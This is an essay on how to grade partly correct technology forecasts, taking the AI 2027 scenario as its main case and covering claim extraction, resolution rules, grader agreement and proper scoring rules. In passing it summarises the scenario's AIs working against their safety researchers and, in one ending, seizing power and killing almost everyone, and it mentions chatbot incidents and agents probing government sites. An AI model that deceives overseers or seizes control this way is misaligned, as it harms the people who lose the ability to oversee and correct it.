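# Judging forecasts that are partly right, and deciding when new evidence makes a published scenario obsolete

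## Milestone, trajectory and scenario forecasts

A technology forecast is a claim about what people will be able to build and when. These forecasts usually turn out partly right. The predicted device may work but arrive years late, or one part of the prediction may come true early while another never does. To grade such a forecast, a reader first has to know what kind of claim the forecaster made.

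*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) shows how awkward it can be to grade a scenario. It is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and surpass humans at every mental task by the end of that year. Its dates have stayed the same, but by November 2025 critics were calling it postponed. A year later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by the same main authors and others, concluded that 2027 looked likely after all.

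### Five kinds of claim

The simplest forecast gives one date for one event. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave March 2027 for a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. A point date is easy to remember, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster was, and arrivals in May 2027 and 2040 would both count as misses. Other point forecasts fix the date and predict a level. In *Footnotes* to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that the AI agents of mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a skilled non-expert scores about 70%.

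A probability distribution over dates supplies the missing information. A forecaster might give an event a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2027, a 30% chance of happening from 2028 through 2030, and a 50% chance of happening later or never. Point dates and distributions over dates are both milestone forecasts, since both concern when a defined event will happen.

A trajectory is the path a quantity takes over time, including its rate of change and its shape. The standard example in AI is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR measures. It is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because it succeeds that often only on easier tasks.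 In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited METR's finding that the horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. They argued that if the doublings kept getting quicker, by March 2027 AIs could complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability.

That argument depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose the horizon is one hour in March 2025 and doubles every four months. After two years and six doublings, it reaches 64 hours, or a little over a week and a half of work. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, takes eleven doublings, so getting there in two years would require an average doubling time of just over two months. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant and superexponential if it shrinks. The AI Futures Project team said, in reply to a reader under its launch post for *AI 2027*, that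 it had put some probability on both.

A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments do slow down substantially, the forecast is void and nobody can score it. (How much slowing counts as "substantial" is the sort of question that a forecaster should settle in advance.)

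Finally, a scenario joins many claims about events, their order and their causes into one story. *AI 2027* is a scenario that contains all four of the other kinds of forecast.

### The story and its measures

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. Its five authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the AI Futures Project to write it; Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

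The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (trained parameters) of its best model. The superhuman coder arrives in March, a superhuman AI researcher in August, and a superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December. These advances are driven by a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI.

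In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest system is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the system. In the "race" ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. AIs with goals of their own come to run government and industry, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and humans keep control. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because they thought it more plausible, but they recommended neither ending.

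In a note added to the foreword of AI 2027 on 22 November 2025, its authors wrote that they did not know exactly when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be built, that their modal (most likely) year at publication had been 2027, and that their medians were somewhat later.

Besides the time horizon, a few measures and milestones recur in arguments about how accurate the scenario has been. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Combining them avoids a problem with individual benchmarks, which stop being informative once systems answer nearly everything on them correctly. The AI company Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

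Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 4 makes overall AI progress less than four times as fast. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still take time and computing power and extra coders bring diminishing returns. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the other half, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that overall progress is roughly twice as fast.

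The Automated Coder (AC) is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It replaces *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder in the AI Futures Project's later forecasts. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the project's milestone for AI that can take over all of AI research, and its definition has changed. In *AI 2027*, a SAR does for every cognitive research task what the superhuman coder does for coding. Lifland and colleagues place the milestone roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human team with no AI. The older definition compares performance task by task, while the newer one depends on what a company would give up. The same system might pass the two tests some months apart, which is a large gap in a scenario where everything happens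 within a year.

### Why the most likely year can be an early one

The November note rests on a distinction that newspapers missed and that is easy to miss. Forecast dates for inventions usually have lopsided distributions. An event that has not happened yet cannot happen before today, but it can be decades late, so the probability bunches up in the near years and trails off in a long tail to the right. Here is an invented forecast of that shape, as somebody might have made it in April 2025:

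| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 10% | 13% |
| 2027 | 18% | 31% |
| 2028 | 14% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031–2035 | 17% | 80% |
| 2036–2045 | 12% | 92% |
| After 2045 | 8% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is mid-2029. The mean, the average of all the dates weighted by probability, depends heavily on the tail. If arrivals after 2045 come in 2060 on average, the mean is 2033, and if they come in 2100, it is 2036. If the forecaster gives any probability to "never", the mean is not finite. For that reason forecasters mostly report medians.

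This forecaster could, without contradiction, set a story in 2027, call it the most likely year, and still think there is a 69% chance that the event will come later. A story set at the mode of a right-skewed distribution has the event happening earlier than its author's median forecast.

Something like this happened with *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the authors' medians for AGI. Kokotajlo's was 2027 in January 2025 and had moved to 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was 2031. The launch announcement is evidence that the note of November 2025 was not an excuse written once events seemed to be running late. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, that the team had kept 2027 because it was still his mode (and because changing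 it would be annoying), and that readers might take the result as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland gave much the same account in August 2026 in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, saying that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when drafting began and that moving it by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting.

Readers can fairly complain about the presentation, because the year is in the title and the project has conceded that it did not report its old medians very prominently. Several newspapers compared the old mode with new medians, which exaggerates any delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, but measured from the middle of his modal year, the same forecast appears to have slipped by three and a half.

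The AI Futures Project warns of another mismatch, between two ways of getting a forecast date from a computer model. A forecaster can run the model once with every uncertain input at its median, or run it thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and take the median of the resulting dates. The two dates can differ significantly, though a headline writer might call either the model's median forecast.

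### Detail and probability

Detail makes a scenario worth reading, but it also makes errors likely. If a story makes twenty independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all twenty are true is about 12%. At 95% each, it is still only 36%. The claims in a real scenario are not independent. For example, governments are more likely to take an interest in AI if it speeds up research a great deal. Links of that sort raise the joint probability, but they cannot raise it above the probability of the least likely claim. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the scenario's AIs end up with. On that estimate, the whole story has at most a 20% chance of coming true exactly as written.

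People often judge a combination of two events to be more probable than one of those events, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. In their best-known example, they described a woman named Linda as a former student activist, and most respondents thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same error. In 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break would follow. The second group gave higher figures, although a break from any cause is at least as likely as a break after an invasion. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to picture.

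When people first read a vivid scenario, they tend to think it more probable than it is. After the fact, they may make the opposite mistake and reject the whole scenario over one wrong detail, even though its author could have predicted from the start that some detail would be wrong.

Leaving out everything improbable would not help either, because the resulting scenario would be unrepresentative of how events will probably go. Lifland explained why on AXRP, using the example of a 3% chance each month of something really strange happening. A writer who picks the most likely course every month will include no strange events, yet the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. Lifland thought that his team had, if anything, included too few such events.

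One older tradition avoids the difficulty by not predicting. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell wrote sets of contrasting stories about the oil market, including one in which the price rose sharply, so that managers would think about such conditions before facing them. Paul Schoemaker, who later gave the method a theoretical footing, argued that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because the vividness that makes a detailed story seem too probable also makes managers less overconfident about the future they already expect. In this tradition, a scenario succeeds if it helps its readers make better decisions, even if it doesn't come true.

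"Our goal is predictive accuracy," Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in the foreword, adding that concrete predictions would make it possible to evaluate years later who was right. They also said that they were not trying to bring about the future they described, and that they hoped it would not happen. Their other statements are closer to Shell's. In his launch post, Kokotajlo hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write what they thought most likely on high-level matters (timing, misalignment, government involvement), but included many specifics because a story needs them.

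Both aims are legitimate, but combining them lets an author reclassify a failed prediction as an illustration afterwards. Scenarios should therefore be judged on what their authors committed to beforehand. *AI 2027* has a table of dated milestones and numerical forecasts in its footnotes and side panel. It is fair to hold its authors to those, but not to illustrative details such as a fictional committee's 6–4 vote.

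### What a grade is for

How strictly to grade a forecast also depends on the purpose of the grade. One purpose is to rate the forecaster, so that others know how far to trust the next prediction. Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on a scenario he wrote in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". In his launch post, Alexander praises the scenario and lists its misses: American chip export controls and AI victories over humans at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, years earlier than Kokotajlo predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. A single scenario is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because its claims tend to succeed or fail together. It is better to have many people answer the same questions, as in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

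Grading can also assess a forecast's model of the world, meaning the causal account that produced its dates. This requires different evidence, because a bad model can produce a good date by luck. A model can also prove faulty before events have had time to refute it, and a tally of hits and misses would not reveal the fault. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the project's median for full coding automation moved by roughly three to five years after *AI 2027*, primarily because its researchers had improved how they modelled the automation of AI research.

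The remaining purpose is to correct the next forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) say they graded their own work because comparing the scenario's pace with reality gave them another way to forecast, alongside their models. An error is most useful for this when its size and direction are known. Their first estimate was that progress ran at about two-thirds of the predicted speed, and a forecaster can use that figure to adjust the next set of dates, which would not be possible knowing only that the forecast was wrong.

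## Breaking a forecast into claims that can be graded

Graders have to decide what a scenario's author claimed before they can count how much of it came true, and this takes more judgement than the counting. Careful graders working from the same document can produce different lists of claims and different rules for settling them, and their totals can differ by a factor of two or more.

Working in a fixed order helps. The grader first decides which text counts, then lists the claims, writes a rule for judging each one, notes which claims depend on others, and sets the weights. The grader looks up what happened only after finishing these steps. At least one other person should also grade the claims.

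### The text and its claims

Forecasters revise their texts, sometimes including the predicted dates. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When they did not, he changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s", as the software engineer Dan Luu noted in a 2022 review of futurists' track records. Ehrlich later denied that he had made predictions at all. It is safest to keep a dated copy of the original and treat each revision as a new forecast. For *AI 2027*, the original is the version of 3 April 2025, without the note added in November.

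Listing the claims in a forecast is harder than it sounds, especially when the forecast is a story. For *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a reader listed everything that could reasonably pass for a prediction in the sections of Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" that cover 2022 to 2024, then graded the list. Some claims were measurable, such as one about the most computing power anyone would spend on a single training run. Others were barely claims, such as "In 2022, the hype is building", which only added a year to Kokotajlo's "The hype is building". The reader also tried using OpenAI's o3-mini as an assistant. The model found two predictions about 2022 that the reader had missed, one in the section on 2024 and the other in an aside that Kokotajlo added a day after posting. But it also merged separate claims into one and moved a claim about 2024 to 2030. Two people who list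 the claims separately and then compare lists will probably miss fewer than one person working alone.

Some sentences about the future make no testable claim, and grading them can inflate the score. Arb Research, a forecasting group that graded predictions by science fiction writers, scored as "unambiguously right" a passage saying that computers "may well" come to foster human creativity to the full. Luu would have left it out, because no outcome could have shown it to be wrong.

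Where a grader divides a passage can also change its score. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Stuart Armstrong, who organised a volunteer grading of the book, counted this as two predictions. One of his assessors marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true, then asked why they were separate in the comments on Armstrong (2013), *Assessing Kurzweil*. The passage is half right if it is divided, but wrong if it is graded as a single prediction. It makes sense to divide a passage where each part would have told readers at the time something new, and most readers in 1999 would already have expected local roads to stay mostly conventional.

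### Rules for settling each claim

Resolution criteria specify which observations would make a claim true, false or void. Ideally, someone writes them before anyone knows the outcome, because people who know the outcome tend to choose whichever reading of the claim fits it. A grader who starts after the outcome is known can get part of the benefit by giving the forecast and its footnotes to someone who has not followed the subject and asking that person to write the criteria.

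Some forecasters publish their predictions as separate claims that can be graded. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions in three forms: an event would happen "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. He could mark a "no earlier than 2019" prediction correct as soon as 2018 had ended without the event.

Even a numerical forecast can be hard to grade if the test it names changes. *AI 2027* forecast that agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside grading from that October, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 62% at the end of September, but on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the test. A reader objected that the two versions were not the same, and older systems did score differently on them. Claude Sonnet 3.7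 went from 28% on the old version to 36% on the new one, while OpenAI's Operator went from 38% to 31%. The grader replied that the point of the forecast survived because skilled people score about 70% on both versions. That is a reasonable reply, but if changing the version can move a score by seven or eight points in either direction, a three-point gap between forecast and result means little.

The outside grader took the forecast to be due in August, but readers disagreed about when in the month. If the deadline was 31 August, a result on 29 September came 29 days late on a forecast made 150 days ahead, an overrun of 19%. If the deadline was 1 August, the result came 59 days late on a forecast made 120 days ahead, an overrun of 49%.

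They also disagreed about whether to count scores from systems that make many attempts in parallel and submit the best one. The outside grader counted them, and credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% in August on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. Lifland and Kokotajlo later put the same model at 74.5%. The forecast was 85%, so it missed by 5 percentage points if those scores count and by 10.5 if they don't.

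The narrative parts of *AI 2027* are harder to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the passages about 2025 with what happened and judged most of them to be on pace. Agents for personal tasks had appeared but struggled to find many users, and specialised coding agents had spread fast. One clear miss was the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months and they estimated at zero to two. Several of their other grades depended on the kinds of judgement calls that come up in grading almost any scenario.

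Some of the text was already true at publication. For example, OpenBrain trains its model to follow a "Spec", a written document of goals and rules. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that this described the world of April 2025 and was an easy prediction. Such claims should be left out of the score. If a list has 20 claims, six of which were already true, and the forecaster got seven of the other 14 right, the score is 65% with the six included and 50% without them.

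Other passages were right in substance but wrong in some details. In the scenario, the coding agents of 2025 take instructions through Slack or Teams, two workplace chat programs, and make substantial code changes on their own. Agents did become much more autonomous, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the prediction correct in spirit, although they did not see especially heavy use of agents through Slack or Teams. That seems fair, since the program used to instruct the agents would hardly have mattered to a reader who had prepared for autonomous coding agents.

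A claim can also come true to the letter but not in spirit. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting superintelligence within about a decade. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) gives him no credit for predicting a "shocking" leap in quality, because AI systems met the benchmarks but the change did not feel as abrupt as he had described. A grader who considers the spirit of a claim only when it helps the forecaster will inflate the total score. To prevent this, the grader can write down the point of each claim along with its resolution criteria, then grade every claim in two columns, one for letter and one for spirit.

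Sometimes people dispute whether a counterexample counts. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote to the prediction excluded behaviour that users prompt or encourage, and users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour but not all of it. Lifland and Kokotajlo call the episode a potential counterexample and leave it unclear how far it should count. A single counterexample is enough to refute a prediction that something will not happen, so the grade depends on whether the exception applies, and the footnote does not cover mixed cases. The claim should be recorded as unresolved, and the total should be reported twice, once with the claim counted as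 right and once with it counted as wrong.

Some forecasts use words that set no threshold. In the scenario, companies "frequently" update their models with more data. Lifland and Kokotajlo count this as correct, partly because releases had become more frequent. A reader who took it to mean something closer to daily or weekly retraining gave it only a B-minus or a B. One of the authors replied that this kind of training comes in early 2027 in the scenario. That rules out the reader's interpretation but sets no minimum, so almost any rate of updating would have passed. Armstrong handled such words sensibly by telling his assessors to ask what a reader in 1999 would have imagined on hearing that people would "routinely" do something, and not to give the forecaster the benefit of the doubt.

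### Dependence and weights

Many claims in a scenario are likely to be right or wrong together, so a simple tally can count one mistake several times. If the superhuman coder in *AI 2027* arrives a year late, the dates for the superhuman AI researcher and for superintelligence will almost certainly be wrong too, and the tally will include three misses. One reader of Armstrong's results suspected that this explained part of the disagreement with Kurzweil, who might count a block of linked failures as one. Linked claims can also inflate a good record. Another reader remarked that somebody could predict computer performance for each of a thousand consecutive minutes, and nearly all the predictions would be right or wrong together.

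When a claim depends on others, it helps to note which ones and grade only what it adds to them. *AI 2027* puts the superhuman researcher five months after the superhuman coder. If the coder arrived late, in March 2028, a grader could still check whether the researcher followed by August 2028. If the coder never arrived, the claim about the interval could not be graded.

The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Of the 15 numerical predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded, seven were about computing power. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75% of the scenario's, while averaging within categories first gives between 58% and 66%. They preferred the lower figures because they consider computing power less informative about the pace of AI progress than other measures. Although this choice made their forecast look less accurate, it is better to set the weights before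 seeing any results, so that readers don't have to wonder about the motive.

Some graders also weight claims by difficulty. The 2025 grading of Kokotajlo's post used a scheme from Arb Research, in which correctness runs from 0 to 2 and difficulty runs from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). A claim's score is the product of the two, and Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 out of a possible 10. The scheme gives credit for hard predictions but also rewards gambling. A claim of difficulty 5 with a 30% chance of being right earns 3 points on average, while a claim of difficulty 1 that is certain to be right earns 2. People also tend to underrate difficulty in hindsight, because events look more predictable once they have happened.

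### How far graders agree

Armstrong first graded ten of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, picked at random. He found five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and could not classify the other. To avoid relying on one judge, he then divided the book's predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers to grade them. Nine of the eighteen people who offered returned grades, 531 in total. Each graded the statements in a different random order, using a five-point scale from "true" to "false" with "cannot decide" in the middle. Armstrong told them to allow Kurzweil two extra years and not to mark down trivial claims.

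One group of volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions, and 42% of their grades were "true" or "weakly true" while 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group on a website called Youtopia, working from nearly the same instructions, gave 30% and 57%. Kurzweil, grading himself, had claimed 127 correct out of 147, or 86%. The two groups' shares of "true" or "weakly true" grades differed by 12 percentage points over nearly the same statements, so a single group's figure is only a rough guide.

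In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, with 34 assessors and 105 statements. This time he also measured how much the assessors disagreed, using the standard deviation of the grades for each statement. Grades ran from 1 to 5, so the standard deviation would be 0 if everyone agreed and 2 if half chose "true" and half "false". The average was 0.97. The assessors were unanimous on just five statements, all of which they graded false. They disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student lacking a computer was "rarely an issue", a phrase that sets no threshold.

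The raw rate of agreement between two graders can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two people grade 40 claims, each calls 28 of them true, and they agree on 30, or 75%. Two people who each marked 70% of claims true at random would be expected to agree on 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The graders should discuss the ten disputed claims and publish both grades for any they still disagree on.

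Only one person graded "What 2026 Looks Like". The grader spent about an hour on it, worked mostly from intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who was not neutral because he was by then working with Kokotajlo. The grader also had o3-mini score the claims about 2022 and 2023 without web access. Its correctness scores differed from the human ones by 0.75 on average, on a scale that spans two points.

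The results also contain arithmetic errors. The bottom row of the table lists eight claims as partly right and six as wrong, but the yearly figures add up to nine and seven. A commenter who noticed this concluded that there were 37 claims, but the correct total is 35. The average correctness is 1.34, not the 1.43 given in the post. These errors hardly change the overall result, but some errors matter more. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the well-known finding that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts to a spreadsheet error. Publishing the grade for every claim gives other people a chance to catch such errors.

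### Strict and lenient totals

The corrected counts for Kokotajlo's post are 19 claims entirely right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. Counting only the entirely right claims gives a score of 54%, and counting the ambiguous or partly right ones as well gives 80%. The share of claims that were entirely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right," then listed some exceptions.

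Luu took the strict approach. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written, excluding those that were too vague. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. The 7% comes from an archived copy of the Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited for the figure of 86%. For comparison, Luu graded nine predictions the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 as written, and between 7 and 8 with credit for getting the direction right.

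| Forecasts | Grader | Claims | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, several dates | Kurzweil | 147 | 78% | 86% |
| Kurzweil, for 2019 | Armstrong's volunteers | 105 | 12% | 24% |
| Yegge, from 2004 | Luu | 9 | 50% | 78–89% |
| Kokotajlo, for 2022–2024 | One reader | 35 | 54% | 80% |

The strict column counts only full successes, except that Yegge's 4.5 includes a half point. The lenient figure for Kurzweil's own count adds 12 predictions that were off by a year or two. The rows are not a ranking of the forecasters, because Kurzweil was looking 20 years ahead and Kokotajlo at most about three.

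Luu objects to the percentages for 2019 in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* because they are shares of all the assessors' grades pooled together, not shares of the predictions. When he averaged the grades for each prediction and rounded, only three of the 105 came out as "true", or 3% instead of 12%. He is right about what the pooled figures measure, but averaging is also biased, because a few dissenters pull the average away from the end of the scale. If 80% of assessors call a claim true (1) and 20% call it false (5), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also lowers the share of "false" from 52% to 30%, which makes Kurzweil look less wrong. The median grade for each claim would be a better summary, since a minority can't move it so easily.

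Graders who agree on a forecaster's total score can still disagree about whether the record is good. Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog Cold Takes that past futurists had done fairly well, but conceded that no clear numerical benchmark separates "fine" from "bad". Luu thinks Karnofsky was too generous, partly because he counted predictions graded "weakly true" as successes.

### When the condition fails

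If the condition of a conditional forecast isn't met, the forecast is void, like a bet on a cancelled match. Armstrong and Sotala also treat plans as conditional forecasts. For example, someone who claims that we could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan isn't wrong merely because nobody has tried.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that all its forecasts would be conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes, for example, a slowdown imposed by governments. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The team edited the materials to match the decision. This makes the later forecasts clearer, but anyone grading the earlier ones needs the old text and may have to ask each forecaster whether they had allowed for slowdowns.

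Companies did slow down that summer and autumn. OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It paused training again in September and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, September 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*). Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (Anthropic, August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

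Even a two-week pause makes progress slower than is technically feasible, but if every pause voided the forecasts, nobody could ever grade them. A short pause at one company also cannot excuse a miss of two years. A workable rule is to extend each deadline by the time lost, and to void the forecast only if the leading companies together lose more than, say, six months. The limit is arbitrary, but it is better to choose it in 2026 than in 2028, when everyone will know which forecasts it would keep from being graded as wrong.

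If the slowdown passes that limit, the forecast should be void for the forecaster's record, whether or not the event happens on time. An on-time event would presumably have come at least as early without the slowdown, which is a reason to count it as a success. But if successes counted and failures were void, the forecaster could gain from the forecast but not lose. The on-time arrival despite the slowdown still suggests that progress was faster than the forecaster thought.

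### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can also affect the events it describes. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that a public prediction can help prevent its own fulfilment. Marx had predicted that the mass of workers would grow poorer, and Merton argued that socialist preaching spread the labour organisations that slowed this process. A forecast can also speed up the progress it predicts. Luu recalls that around the turn of the century, chip companies raced to beat the progress predicted in their industry's published roadmap, and for a while they consistently did.

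*AI 2027* could change how people act in ways that make its forecast less accurate or more accurate. If a government slowed AI development after reading it, the missed dates would be a sign that the warning had worked. A vivid story about a race with China might also make one more likely.

Forecasters can easily abuse the defence that an event did not happen because their warning worked, so they should have to show that somebody acted because of the forecast and that the action was enough to prevent the event. The pauses of 2026 are poor evidence that *AI 2027* worked as a warning, because they followed incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's own AI systems, which would have alarmed the companies anyway. Some forecasters rule out this defence in advance. Ehrlich wrote that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so he could not later say that his warning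 had saved them.

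## Scoring probabilities over dates

Resolution criteria let a grader mark most claims true, false or void, but not a forecast that spreads probability over several years. If someone gave an event a 20% chance of happening in 2028 and it happened that year, they were neither right nor wrong. A scoring rule turns the stated probabilities and the outcome into a score that a grader can compare with other forecasters' scores. Atmospheric scientists developed many of these rules to check weather forecasts, and by the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), economists and psychologists had adopted them too.

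### Three scores

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, divide their probability for some milestone among five periods:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A is fairly sure of 2027, and B has no idea.

The logarithmic score is ln p, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the period in which the event happened. A perfect score is 0, and all others are negative. A forecaster who gave that period a probability of 0 scores minus infinity.

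The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is a penalty, so lower is better. Its formula is Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)², where pᵢ is the probability given to period i, and oᵢ is 1 for the period in which the event happened and 0 for the others. The score ranges from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, people often use (p − o)² for the "yes" alone, which gives half the score.

The ranked probability score is also a penalty, but it uses running totals. Its formula is Σ(Pₖ − Oₖ)², where Pₖ is the probability that the event happens by the end of period k, and Oₖ is 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't. The score is therefore the sum of the yes-or-no Brier scores for "by the end of 2027", "by the end of 2028", and so on through the list.

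As the periods get shorter, the sum approaches an integral called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), ∫(F(s) − O(s))² ds, where F(s) is the forecast probability that the event happens by time s, and O(s) switches from 0 to 1 when it happens. The result is in units of time, such as years. If a forecaster names one date with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that date and the real one, so a grader can put single dates and full distributions on the same scale. But if a forecaster gives some probability to "never" and the event happens, the integral is infinite, and the grader has to end it at a fixed date, such as 2045.

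### Why honesty pays under these rules

Gneiting and Raftery, in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007), call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by stating probabilities other than the ones they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probabilities worsens their expected score.

Under the yes-or-no Brier score, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The stated probability affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%.

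The ranked score and the CRPS add up Brier scores for different deadlines. Misstating the probability for any of those deadlines raises the expected total, so both are strictly proper too (for the CRPS, as long as the forecast has a finite mean). Under the logarithmic score, someone who believes the probabilities qᵢ but states pᵢ expects to score Σqᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) worse than if they had stated qᵢ. That sum is never negative and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match.

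Giving points for being close rewards forecasters for misstating their probabilities. Suppose a grader awards the total probability that a forecaster placed on the right period and its immediate neighbours. If A states the probabilities in the table and believes them, A's expected score is 0.84. If A instead claims to be certain of 2028, which A considers only 20% likely, the expected score rises to 0.95, because A thinks there is a 95% chance that the event will come in 2027, 2028 or 2029. Gneiting and Raftery mention a weather score of roughly this kind, published in 1999, and class it as improper.

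Giving a point for any answer within a year of the actual year has the same effect, since naming a year amounts to claiming certainty about it. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, set out which dates other measures of closeness reward. Forecasters do best to name their median if the penalty is the number of years between the named date and the real one, and their mean if the grader squares that number. No rule of this sort rewards naming the peak of a continuous distribution over dates, but if forecasters name whole calendar years, a grader can reward naming the most likely one by giving credit only for the exact year.

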